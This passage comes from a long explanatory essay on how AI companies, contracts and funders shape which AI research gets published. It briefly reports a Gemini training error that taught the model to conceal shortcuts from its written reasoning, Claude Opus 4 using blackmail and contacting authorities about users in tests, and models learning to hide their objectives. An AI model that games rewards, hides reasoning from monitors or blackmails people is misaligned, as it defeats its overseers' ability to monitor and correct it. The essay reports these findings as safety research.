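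Even if Dean's criticisms were fair, they may not have been the deciding factor. If the paper had omitted relevant research, the obvious remedy was to add it before the final version was due. Removing the Google authors' names would have left the omissions in place and only stopped readers from associating the argument with Google, which suggests that Google was concerned about its reputation. A company may reasonably not want its name on work it considers poor, but Le Roux's remark suggests that Google did not normally apply that standard.

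The paper came out in March 2021 with Gebru's name on it and a note explaining that an employer had required some of its seven authors to remove their names. By then the dispute had made the paper famous. Google also reorganized its ethics researchers so that Megan Kacholia, the executive who had dismissed Gebru, no longer oversaw them.

### Embargo and refusal at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times, which had spoken to seven current and former research scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Two shorter articles, ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* and Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, retell the same report, so they are not independent confirmation.

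DeepMind reportedly began holding "strategic" papers on generative AI for up to six months and refused to publish some papers at all. The refused papers covered several kinds of research, and DeepMind's reasons for withholding them would have varied.

| What the paper contained | Who could use it | Likely reason to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Details of how Gemini works | Rivals, who could copy them | Commercial |
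| A comparison in which Gemini did worse than a rival | Customers choosing a model | Reputation-based, and commercial if sales would suffer |
| Weaknesses in OpenAI's models | OpenAI, its customers and possibly attackers | Reputation-based, if DeepMind feared looking hostile; harm-based, if attackers could exploit them |

Asking what a rival would learn from a paper helps separate commercial reasons for withholding it from reputational ones. A paper that explains a new training method might save a rival months of work. A comparison between Gemini and a rival's model gives away much less, because both are on sale and the rival can run the same tests itself. Withholding the comparison mainly keeps it from customers and the press. The motive is still partly commercial, since customers who think less of Gemini may buy something else, but DeepMind can't justify the decision as protecting an invention.

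Commercial motives explain a six-month embargo better than concern for reputation does. The company gets half a year to use a method before its rivals can read about it, and the researchers can still publish. An embarrassing result will still be embarrassing after six months, but the delay can help because the company may have replaced the model by then and can call the problem old.

ITdaily reports that DeepMind blocked some papers about weaknesses in other companies' systems to avoid appearing "hostile". A person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that the company did not block papers on security vulnerabilities and routinely published them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaw. Both accounts could be true of different papers. Nobody has published the blocked papers or the reviewers' comments, so outsiders can't check either account.

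DeepMind responded that it still shared a great deal of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed. The change followed its 2023 merger with Google Brain, Google's other main AI laboratory. One researcher called not being able to publish a "career killer", and some left because of the restrictions. Those who left may have strong feelings about the policy, but they gave up well-paid jobs over it, and the company's response supports part of what they said.

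### Helen Toner's paper

Companies find it harder to control publication when the author works elsewhere. In October 2023 Helen Toner, a member of OpenAI's board, and two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a paper on how governments and companies can make promises believable by accepting a loss. As an example, they contrasted OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT with Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, and were more favourable to Anthropic.

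Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, writes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "laid into" Toner over the paper. In an email seen by The New York Times, Altman told colleagues that he had reprimanded her. He considered the paper dangerous to the company because the Federal Trade Commission, an American regulator, was investigating OpenAI, and criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the paper as academic work.

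OpenAI's board members arguably had a duty to criticise the company when it acted rashly, because the board belonged to a non-profit whose stated mission was to benefit humanity. Altman's objection would be reasonable at an ordinary company, where directors are supposed to look after shareholders' interests. OpenAI had no power over what Georgetown published, and the paper was already out, so Altman could only make its author regret it. This may have discouraged other people with ties to OpenAI, but there is no record of anyone dropping a paper as a result.

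### Miles Brundage's departure

Miles Brundage worked on OpenAI's study of how GPT-2 might be misused and later led the company's AGI Readiness team, which considered how prepared OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence. He left in October 2024 after more than six years and said OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could publish.

Brundage wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and examined its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to write about everything he thought important. He did not accuse the company of burying a particular result. He accepted that a company needs some restrictions, and had helped write OpenAI's own, but Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* quotes him as saying they had "become too much".

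Internal review can stop a company's researchers from publishing unfavourable findings even when nobody intends to suppress them. Each objection from a lawyer, policy adviser or press officer may be reasonable, but answering them all can take so much of an author's time that the paper is no longer worth finishing. This affects critical papers more, because authors need to consult few people about a paper that praises the company.

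Brundage had other reasons to leave. He wanted to work on issues that affected the whole industry, and he thought people often dismissed warnings from industry as hype. OpenAI was also disbanding his team and moving its staff to other teams. Meyer suggests that losing the economists on his team to another manager may have finally prompted him to leave, though Brundage did not say so.

OpenAI offered Brundage money, computing power and early access to its models for his independent work, which suggests it did not want to silence him. In a statement, a spokesperson said the company was excited to follow that work, but did not address his complaint about publishing. Brundage had not decided whether to accept the offer, because he thought the help might compromise his independence or appear to.

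### OpenAI's economists

In December 2025 WIRED, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic damage AI might do. Employment is one of the subjects on which bad news could hurt the company most, because politicians and customers care about whether AI will take people's jobs.

Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September and went to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that his farewell message to colleagues described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of his team had left in recent months.

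OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied in an internal message that he did not think the company should avoid difficult subjects. But he argued that OpenAI was not only a research institution, because it put the technology into the world, and so it should "build the solutions" as well as point out problems. A spokesperson told WIRED that the team did rigorous work to help the public understand how AI was affecting the economy, including where it might cause disruption.

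As a rule for publication, Kwon's position treats good and bad news differently, although a company that causes a problem should help to solve it. Gizmodo mentions the team's finding that AI could save an average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day, which can be published without solving anything first. A finding that AI was putting young accountants out of work would have to wait until someone had a plan to help them, even though governments might need the finding to make that plan.

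Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's staff understood the position as a rule. A few months before Kwon's message became public, a former OpenAI policy researcher said anonymously that it was much harder to get approval for a paper that described a problem without offering a solution.

The public accounts describe a general tendency and do not identify a study that OpenAI blocked. OpenAI had earlier published uncomfortable economic research. In 2023, its researchers estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the work tasks of about 80% of American workers. This is consistent with the complaint that the company later became more careful about publishing such findings.

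### Moving the people who do the research

A company can also change who supervises a team. OpenAI's economists worked under its chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, who reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and a former political adviser known for managing crises. Lehane's department exists to improve OpenAI's standing with governments and the public, so an unfavourable finding makes its work harder. He may never have interfered with a study, but his position gave the economists reason to expect he might.

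Google made a similar change in 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in August that the company was moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. The newspaper had reviewed the internal email announcing the move. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) describes the transfer as part of a wider reorganisation planned for early September.

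DeepMind's AI responsibility team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically. Drecksler (2026) reports in *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* that staff told managers the move would make them less independent and narrow their view of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports a fear that the team would become worse at detecting threats.

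Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products. Earlier, when it moved other responsible AI teams in the opposite direction, into DeepMind, Google's *Building for our AI future* said this would put them "closer to where the models are built and scaled". The two reasons don't strictly contradict each other, since a team can benefit from working beside both engineers and similar teams. But Google has not explained why being close to the models now matters less, or why the combined teams belong with its lobbyists.

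An earlier Google team, Responsible Innovation, had also worked within global affairs. According to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, this small team was Google's main internal watchdog on AI ethics. Four people familiar with the changes said it lost its leader and was facing a restructuring in early 2024. Google said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details.

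None of this shows that Google moved the 90 people in order to control their findings. What they publish would be better evidence, but a few months is too short a time to judge it. If their reports on Gemini are shorter, vaguer or published later than those they wrote inside DeepMind, the staff's fears will look justified.

### Contracts that forbid criticism

Nearly every technology company uses non-disclosure agreements, which bar employees from revealing confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticising the company, even if what they say is true and already public. It could stop a former employee of an AI company from saying that its published safety tests are poor, even if the criticism reveals no secrets.

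OpenAI used non-disparagement agreements from at least 2019. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. The practice became public because Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign and then spoke to Piper. He had expected his refusal to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

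Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, that he had not known about the threat, and that he was embarrassed. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. He may have signed them without reading every clause, so his signature does not prove that he was lying. OpenAI dropped the requirement and released most former employees from their promises. The documents and the company's admission make this the best-documented case of its kind.

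On 3 November 2026, the Washington Post reported that some DeepMind employees in London had contracts that barred them from criticising Google even after they left. The report was based on one employment contract and interviews with two current workers, who remained anonymous because they feared retaliation, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Google confirmed that such clauses existed but did not say how many people had signed one.

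Two DeepMind researchers resigned in October over the company's military work, which prompted colleagues in Britain to check their own contracts, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Dozens of employees then discussed the clause internally, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*, according to Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026).

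Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who resigned on 20 October, publicly criticised Google despite the clause. Her complaint was about Google's contracts with the Israeli government and the American military, not a research finding. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but that risking a lawsuit from one of the world's most valuable companies was different.

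Google answered that it did not enforce the restriction against former employees, and an executive told British staff the same that week. The company has removed the clause from new contracts but not from existing ones. A spokesperson said, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility" (Schimkowitz, 2026, *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*).

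If Google never intends to enforce the clause, it would lose nothing by deleting it. One employee concluded that its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". A more mundane explanation is that changing existing contracts takes legal work and companies seldom give up a right unless pressed. The effect on employees is much the same either way. A researcher who issued a public warning would bear the whole cost of any lawsuit, while the warning would mostly benefit strangers. Even a 1% chance of a ruinous lawsuit may keep a researcher quiet, and whistleblower laws protect only some kinds of disclosure.

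An executive's assurance lowers that chance but doesn't remove it, because a later executive could change the policy. The new contracts give recruits stronger protection, but the people who know most about Google's existing models signed the old contracts.

### Self-censorship

Researchers who expect their company to refuse publication may never begin a study. Suppose a researcher at a chatbot company has time for only one. She thinks a study of how the chatbot helps students has a 90% chance of approval, and a study of how often it gives dangerous medical advice has a 30% chance. If she considers only her career, she would choose the medical study only if publishing it would be more than three times as valuable to her.

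She probably wouldn't think of this as censorship. She would pick the more promising project, and the company would have no refusal on record. If all its staff reasoned this way, the company could truthfully say that it approved nearly every paper they submitted.

There is very little direct evidence of self-censorship. Two DeepMind employees told the Washington Post that the restrictions discouraged public discussion, but two accounts aren't enough to show how common this is. Researchers also abandon projects for many ordinary reasons. The strongest evidence for self-censorship is indirect. Gebru lost her job after a dispute over a paper, Altman reprimanded Toner over another, and colleagues of both heard about it. Google's rule on sensitive topics also required researchers to talk to public relations staff before starting a project, when it is relatively easy to persuade them to choose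 another subject.

### Damaging results that companies publish

Companies sometimes publish findings that embarrass them. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a mistake in a training run. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text to see whether the model is cheating. Google had meant to penalise the model for taking shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well.

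The penalty taught the model to be less open about cheating. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The number it openly discussed fell by 61%, which could easily have looked like success.

Google could probably have kept this finding to itself, because no customer had complained and outsiders have no access to its training runs. Instead, it published exact figures that other developers can use and admitted an error in the process that a safety team most needs to get right. This case is evidence against the belief that AI companies always bury unfavourable results.

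Google also had fairly little to lose by disclosing the mistake. OpenAI had already reported in 2025 that penalising a model for bad thoughts can teach it to hide them, so Google gave away no important secret. Google used the mistake to support its own policy of normally not penalising written reasoning. It had also found the problem itself, which readers could take as a sign of competence. A finding that a product was putting its current customers at risk would have been a harder test of Google's willingness to publish unfavourable results.

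Anthropic drew more criticism for its candour in May 2025, when it reported that Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in an invented scenario and, in other tests, had contacted the authorities about users it thought were doing something seriously wrong. Many news articles treated this as a scandal peculiar to Claude, though other companies might have found similar behaviour if they had looked. Some readers even thought Anthropic was advertising the reporting of users as a feature, although Anthropic called it one of the "more concerning extremes" in the model's system card. When only one company publishes such tests, it takes blame that might belong to the whole industry, which gives other companies a reason not to publish theirs.

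These examples show that companies do publish some damaging findings. They can't show what proportion becomes public, because nobody outside the companies knows how many there are. They also don't contradict the accounts from DeepMind and OpenAI, since a company can publish one unfavourable result and block another.

### Safety methods that stay private

Companies also keep some safety research to themselves, even when it isn't unfavourable. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote that more people there worked on safety than outsiders might think, but that most of their work went unpublished. Anthropic researchers have said privately that they are generally free to publish, although the company doesn't publish everything. They said they weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

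Most unpublished work probably stays unpublished because turning an internal experiment into a paper can take weeks, and many experiments make only a small improvement to something already known. A method for breaking a model's safeguards may also be dangerous to publish. The more serious charge is that companies withhold useful safety methods to stay ahead of rivals or avoid awkward questions from regulators.

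There is a precedent in the car industry. Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) studied why self-driving car companies were reluctant to share crash data, and found that some regarded their safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. Customers will pay for a car that crashes less often, so a company that teaches its rivals how to prevent crashes gives up part of that advantage.

This argument applies better to some AI safety research than to the rest. A business will pay for an assistant that doesn't make things up or run unauthorised tasks on its computers. It has much less reason to pay extra for a slightly lower chance of a worldwide catastrophe, because everyone would benefit, including other companies' customers. An AI company therefore gains little in sales by withholding a method that only prevents catastrophes. The temptation to withhold a method is strongest when it both improves the product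 and helps prevent catastrophes. For example, a technique for catching a model that secretly uses its owner's computing power saves customers money and may also help to stop a far more dangerous model.

Many safety methods also help companies build better models. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI follow human wishes. People rate a model's answers, and training favours the ones they prefer. This also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. A company that keeps the next such method private may be protecting its profits, slowing a dangerous race to build more powerful AI, or both.

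If the method stays private, researchers elsewhere may spend months rediscovering it, and rivals may build equally powerful models without it. Some of the repeated work is useful, since a result is more believable when a second team reaches it in a different way. But nobody can compare the two results while one is secret. Rivals also might not adopt the method if it were published, especially if it made their models slower or more expensive.

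Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, can share safety information with each other without publishing it. A company that withholds a method mainly because it fears bad publicity should be fairly willing to share it there, since journalists won't see it, but a company that wants to keep a competitive advantage should be much less willing, since the other members are its rivals. What each company shares would therefore be evidence of why it withholds research, but the forum has not published its full information-sharing agreement.

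## How funders influence what is studied and published

Researchers outside AI companies can publish without approval from an employer's lawyers, but they depend on companies, charities, governments and investors for money, data and computing power. A funder can influence research without reading a draft.

### Four routes of influence

A funder decides which questions get money, and it may also decide who gets data and computing power. It can write conditions into a contract, such as a right to approve papers or to keep its name secret. Researchers who hope for another grant may avoid displeasing a funder even if it has never asked them for anything.

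| Route | Invented example | What outsiders can find |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | A company pays for studies of careless users but not of its own software | The projects that got money, but rarely the rejected ones |
| Data and computing power | A company answers one university's request for data and ignores another's | Thanks to the company in the papers that appear |
| Contract terms | A charity must approve any paper before the authors submit it | The signed contract, if someone reveals it |
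| Anticipation of renewal | A laboratory director drops an awkward project a year before a grant ends | Nothing |

Contract terms are usually the only form of funder influence that leaves a clear record. A signed contract sets out what the researchers may not do, and anyone can read those restrictions if it becomes public. By contrast, a funder can reject a proposal for many reasons, and a director who drops a project may not admit the reason even to herself. Public arguments about funding therefore tend to be about contracts, though rejected proposals and dropped projects may matter more.

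The tobacco industry's influence on research is unusually well documented because lawsuits made its private papers public. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, describe the Council for Tobacco Research, which American cigarette companies founded in the 1950s to support independent scientists. By 1986 the council had awarded $130 million in grants and funded nearly 2,600 papers. Much of this research was good, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the effects of smoking on health. The people who chose the projects, usually lawyers, turned down proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous but funded research into whether keeping pet birds caused lung cancer. Choosing projects this way let the council influence research without requiring scientists to lie.

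An example from tobacco funding shows why researchers worry that a funder won't renew its support. After law students at the University of Toronto helped to bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor, Imperial Tobacco withheld its usual funding for the law faculty's annual conference. Other faculties could see from this that they might lose funding too, even if no company had threatened them.

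Data and computing power matter more in AI research than they did in tobacco research. Tobacco researchers could buy cigarettes to study, but AI researchers, including independent evaluators such as METR, depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

### What medicine has measured

Medical researchers have studied the effects of sponsorship for decades. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical studies. The review combined 75 studies that together compared more than 8,000 trials. Trials sponsored by the manufacturer were about 27% more likely than other trials to find that a drug or device worked, and about 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

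The sponsored trials did no worse on standard checks of their methods, so sloppy work doesn't explain the gap. A company can honestly get a good result by comparing its drug with a weak alternative, or by testing only drugs that already look promising.

Other studies also link industry funding to results that favour the sponsor. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of highly cited trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those that also had other funders. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses research on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 experiments funded solely by the drinks industry had an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19.

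Sponsors of drug trials often control the data too. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet*. Only one trial had academics enter the data without help from the sponsor or its contractors.

Funding can also tilt a body of AI research even when each study is competent and honest, but the size of the effect in drug trials doesn't carry over to AI. Trials usually name their funders and are similar enough to compare fairly, while AI papers often do neither. It is also obvious which result of a drug trial would be good for the sponsor, whereas a developer may be embarrassed or pleased by a study that finds its model is alarmingly good at hacking. And much AI research is closer to basic science than to a product test. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry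 Market Drugs* notes that much less is known about sponsorship in basic science, even in medicine.

Anyone can pay to test a chatbot that is on sale, whereas a drug company can keep its patients' records private. This gives outsiders one advantage in studying AI, but only with released models.

### Technology money in universities

Abdalla and Abdalla used CVs and other public information to count how many computer science professors had taken money from large technology companies. They checked all 267 tenure-track research professors in the computer science departments of MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. "Any financial tie" in the table includes past jobs, internships and doctoral fellowships. The percentages leave out professors whose funding the researchers couldn't determine.

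| Professors | Direct grants or awards | Any financial tie |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Those working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Those with a paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 58% is more informative than the 97% that critics of the industry often cite. Professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have direct grants than AI professors in general. Companies may simply have been paying for AI research, and some of the professors they paid also wrote about ethics.

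The study also lacks data on direct grants for 118 of the 267 professors, so the true share of them with grants could be anywhere from 29% to 73%. It measured the professors' ties to industry but not their conclusions, so it can't show whether those with grants were more favorable to the industry. Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove any intent to influence academics, but they think the money distorts research regardless.

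*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined what researchers with ties to industry work on. The team took 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals and searched public records for authors who, within the three to five years for which the journals require disclosure, had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them or collaborated with their employees.

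Readers could have found a tie in 20% of the papers from the text alone, but the search found one in 49%. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. The most common kind was collaboration, which can mean having once written a paper with a Google employee, a much weaker tie than a salary.

The ties were also concentrated. Only 21% of the authors had any, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of support. Authors with six or more papers in the sample almost always had a tie. About a third of the academic editors also had one. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the papers had an author, editor or reviewer with a tie. This estimate is less certain because they assume that anonymous reviewers resemble the few who agreed to be named.

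Industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share false news and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. Papers on false news received about half as many citations each as papers on the platforms, but there were nearly twice as many of them. The public therefore hears more about users' mistakes than about the products, which suits the companies. It is unclear from the study whether industry money changed researchers' interests or went to people whose interests already suited the companies.

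Bak-Coleman and colleagues withheld their own dataset because they couldn't conceal the identities of the researchers in it. Avoiding harm to those researchers is a plausible reason, but withholding the data means that nobody else can easily check the list of ties.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Industry-funded papers had a growing influence on later work and increasingly cited each other. These trends could mean that companies set the research agenda, or that people who train large models mostly need to read work by others who do the same.

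### FrontierMath

A well-known dispute about funding in AI research arose from a contract term. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems that can take an expert hours or days to solve. The more than 60 mathematicians who contributed signed non-disclosure agreements and weren't supposed to discuss the problems even by email, because a model trained on the answers can get a high score without being good at mathematics.

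On 20 December OpenAI announced a model called o3 and said it had solved about 25% of the FrontierMath problems, when the previous best was 2%. Around the same time Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. In January a contractor on the project complained in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's support.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It had asked before the November announcement but received permission only ahead of the o3 launch.

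The contract did allow Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but Epoch AI told only some of them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the group should have insisted on being open with its contributors.

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had promised, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. Critics replied that a company can exploit a benchmark without training on it, by testing dozens of small experimental models and keeping whichever changes raise the score. OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3. Epoch AI later tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. The difference between the two scores doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because it may have used more computing power for its own test. But outsiders had a harder time judging the original score because they had learned so late who owned the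 problems.

There is no sign that OpenAI interfered with Epoch AI's findings, and Epoch AI was free to test any company's model and publish the results. The secrecy still did harm, because some mathematicians might have refused to help if they had known that an AI company would get their work, and for the first few weeks readers thought the benchmark was more independent than it was. The economist Paul Romer writes in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI "secretly paid" for privileged access.

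Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish such arrangements. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* now discloses OpenAI's funding and exclusive access. The same page reports that in June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems. OpenAI had paid for an audit of FrontierMath that year, so funding doesn't always discourage the publication of bad news.

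### Philanthropic funders

OpenAI was never Epoch AI's main source of money. A reader of the contractor's post estimated that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million. By October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*, a single philanthropic organisation, Coefficient Giving, had given the group nearly $48 million. That is about 96% of all the grants and donations for which Epoch AI gives an amount. (It doesn't publish its fees for paid work, which has included projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.)

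Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has long regarded advanced AI as a possible cause of global catastrophe. A researcher who needs its next grant has the same reason not to disappoint it as one who needs a company's grant, even though Coefficient Giving doesn't sell chatbots. Epoch AI says that its staff disagree about whether faster progress in AI would be good, and that it looks for full editorial independence when choosing partners. Nothing suggests that Coefficient Giving has asked Epoch AI for a particular conclusion. But Epoch AI couldn't easily replace the large amount of money it gets from Coefficient Giving, and outsiders can't tell whether this affects what it studies.

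A more specific complaint concerns biological weapons. In November 2023 a blogger known as 1a3orn published *Propaganda or Science*, a review of the evidence behind a policy paper that argued against publishing the weights of highly capable models. 1a3orn found that much of this evidence traced back to one exercise at MIT, in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The exercise had no comparison group of students with only a search engine, so it couldn't show what the chatbots had added. Open Philanthropy had funded nearly all the papers that 1a3orn considered weak, and the blogger accused it of supporting research that would reach the same conclusion whatever the truth was.

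One reply to the charge of corruption is that a funder worried about pandemics will naturally support people who share the worry. Kevin Esvelt, whose group ran the exercise, was warning about the misuse of biotechnology long before chatbots could discuss it, so the funding doesn't explain his concern. This is a good reply to that charge, but it doesn't address the complaint that the exercise lacked a comparison group, which a more sceptical funder might have demanded.

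Another reply is that organisations funded by Open Philanthropy have also published reassuring results, which they would be unlikely to do if its grants dictated their conclusions. Politico reported that the research organisation RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. In January 2024, RAND reported on an exercise in which some teams planned a biological attack using a language model and the internet, while others used only the internet. It found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were.

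The models have since improved, and Anthropic's later concern about Claude Opus 4 makes the original fear look more reasonable. But it doesn't make the early evidence any better, because a funder can be right about a danger and still pay for poor research on it.

### A change of policy at the National Science Foundation

Government funders can redirect many researchers with a single announcement. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which pays for a large part of American academic computer science, said it would not support research meant to combat misinformation if the work could be used to infringe Americans' freedom of speech. It also began cancelling existing grants.

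The rule, though not specific to AI, affected research on mass-produced deceptive text, and OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 partly out of fear of such text. A university team that wanted to study how to counter machine-written propaganda now had to persuade the foundation that its work did not threaten anyone's speech, or look for money elsewhere.

Supporters of the change argued that officials had used misinformation research to press social media companies to remove lawful posts. The foundation published its rule, so in this case the choice of questions left a record, although that record doesn't include the proposals that researchers decided not to write.

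### Investors and Anthropic's stock market listing

Investors seldom pay for a particular study, but an AI company's research depends on their money. Anthropic raised that money privately until 2026. WJLTA's *The LLM Public Offering* (2026) points out that privately funded AI companies avoided the disclosure duties that come with selling shares to the public. Anthropic published its registration document, an S-1, on 26 October and joined Nasdaq in November. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

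Anthropic is now legally required to tell investors about material risks, meaning risks a reasonable investor would consider important. Investors can sue if it misleads them. It must also file annual and quarterly reports and announce certain major events. Its earlier promises to publish safety information were mostly policies it had set itself and could change.

But the new duty protects investors, and harm to strangers that nobody can trace to Anthropic may have little effect on the value of its shares. Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026) similarly argues in the Fortune article *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the company said little about the risks to everyone else.

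The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 is extraordinarily long. Meta's had 15,600 words when it went public, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of the warnings. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it might therefore become less able to measure whether they were aligned. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

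Such warnings are less candid than they look. A company that has warned investors about a danger in general terms is harder to sue if the danger materialises, so its lawyers have good reason to add more warnings, and their length mostly reflects legal caution. Describing a specific test that a model failed would be more useful to the public, but it is also more likely to hurt the share price.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down the danger. In his view, the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem and understated how much it would sacrifice for safety. The website The State of AI had written beforehand that using the language of Anthropic's own worried staff would give evidence to hostile lawyers and politicians, while milder language would leave those staff on record contradicting the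 company.

Ordinary shareholders have little formal power over Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that a company organised by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. These arrangements predate the sale of shares. According to a Harvard Law School paper reported by Fortune (2026), only three for-profit companies, including Anthropic, have had guardians who can overrule investors for the sake of a mission. One of the other two failed badly, and the other had already been through a crisis.

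Investors can still influence Anthropic because it will probably need more money from them. Mowshowitz estimates that it has committed roughly $800 billion to buying computing power and has $131 billion in hand. Before the listing, Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advised investors to look for disclosures about safety incidents, but also to watch whether stronger safeguards might slow product releases. Shareholders who follow this advice will reward Anthropic for disclosing safety problems but penalize it for expensive measures to address them.

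So far there is little sign that the punishment is working. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models within weeks of its listing. A company dominated by its shareholders would probably not have done that, though a few weeks is too short to judge how Anthropic will behave after a bad year.

### Selection and persuasion

When researchers funded by a company reach conclusions that suit the company, the funding may have changed their views, or the company may have chosen researchers who already agreed with it. The results can look similar in both cases.

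Suppose 100 researchers each write one paper on whether a chatbot makes teenagers lonelier. Half follow teenagers for a year, and 80% of their papers find harm. The other half run one-hour experiments, and 20% of their papers find harm, because loneliness takes longer than an hour to develop. In total, 50 of the 100 papers find harm.

The chatbot's maker then gives grants to 40 researchers, each of whom can now write three papers instead of one.

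| | Selection | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the grants | 40 people who run one-hour experiments | 20 people from each half |
| What the grants change | Only the number of papers | The 20 who ran year-long studies switch to one-hour experiments |
| Funded papers that find harm | 24 of 120 (20%) | 24 of 120 (20%) |
| All papers that find harm | 66 of 180 (37%) | 54 of 180 (30%) |
| The same 40 people's papers before the grants | 20% found harm | 50% found harm |

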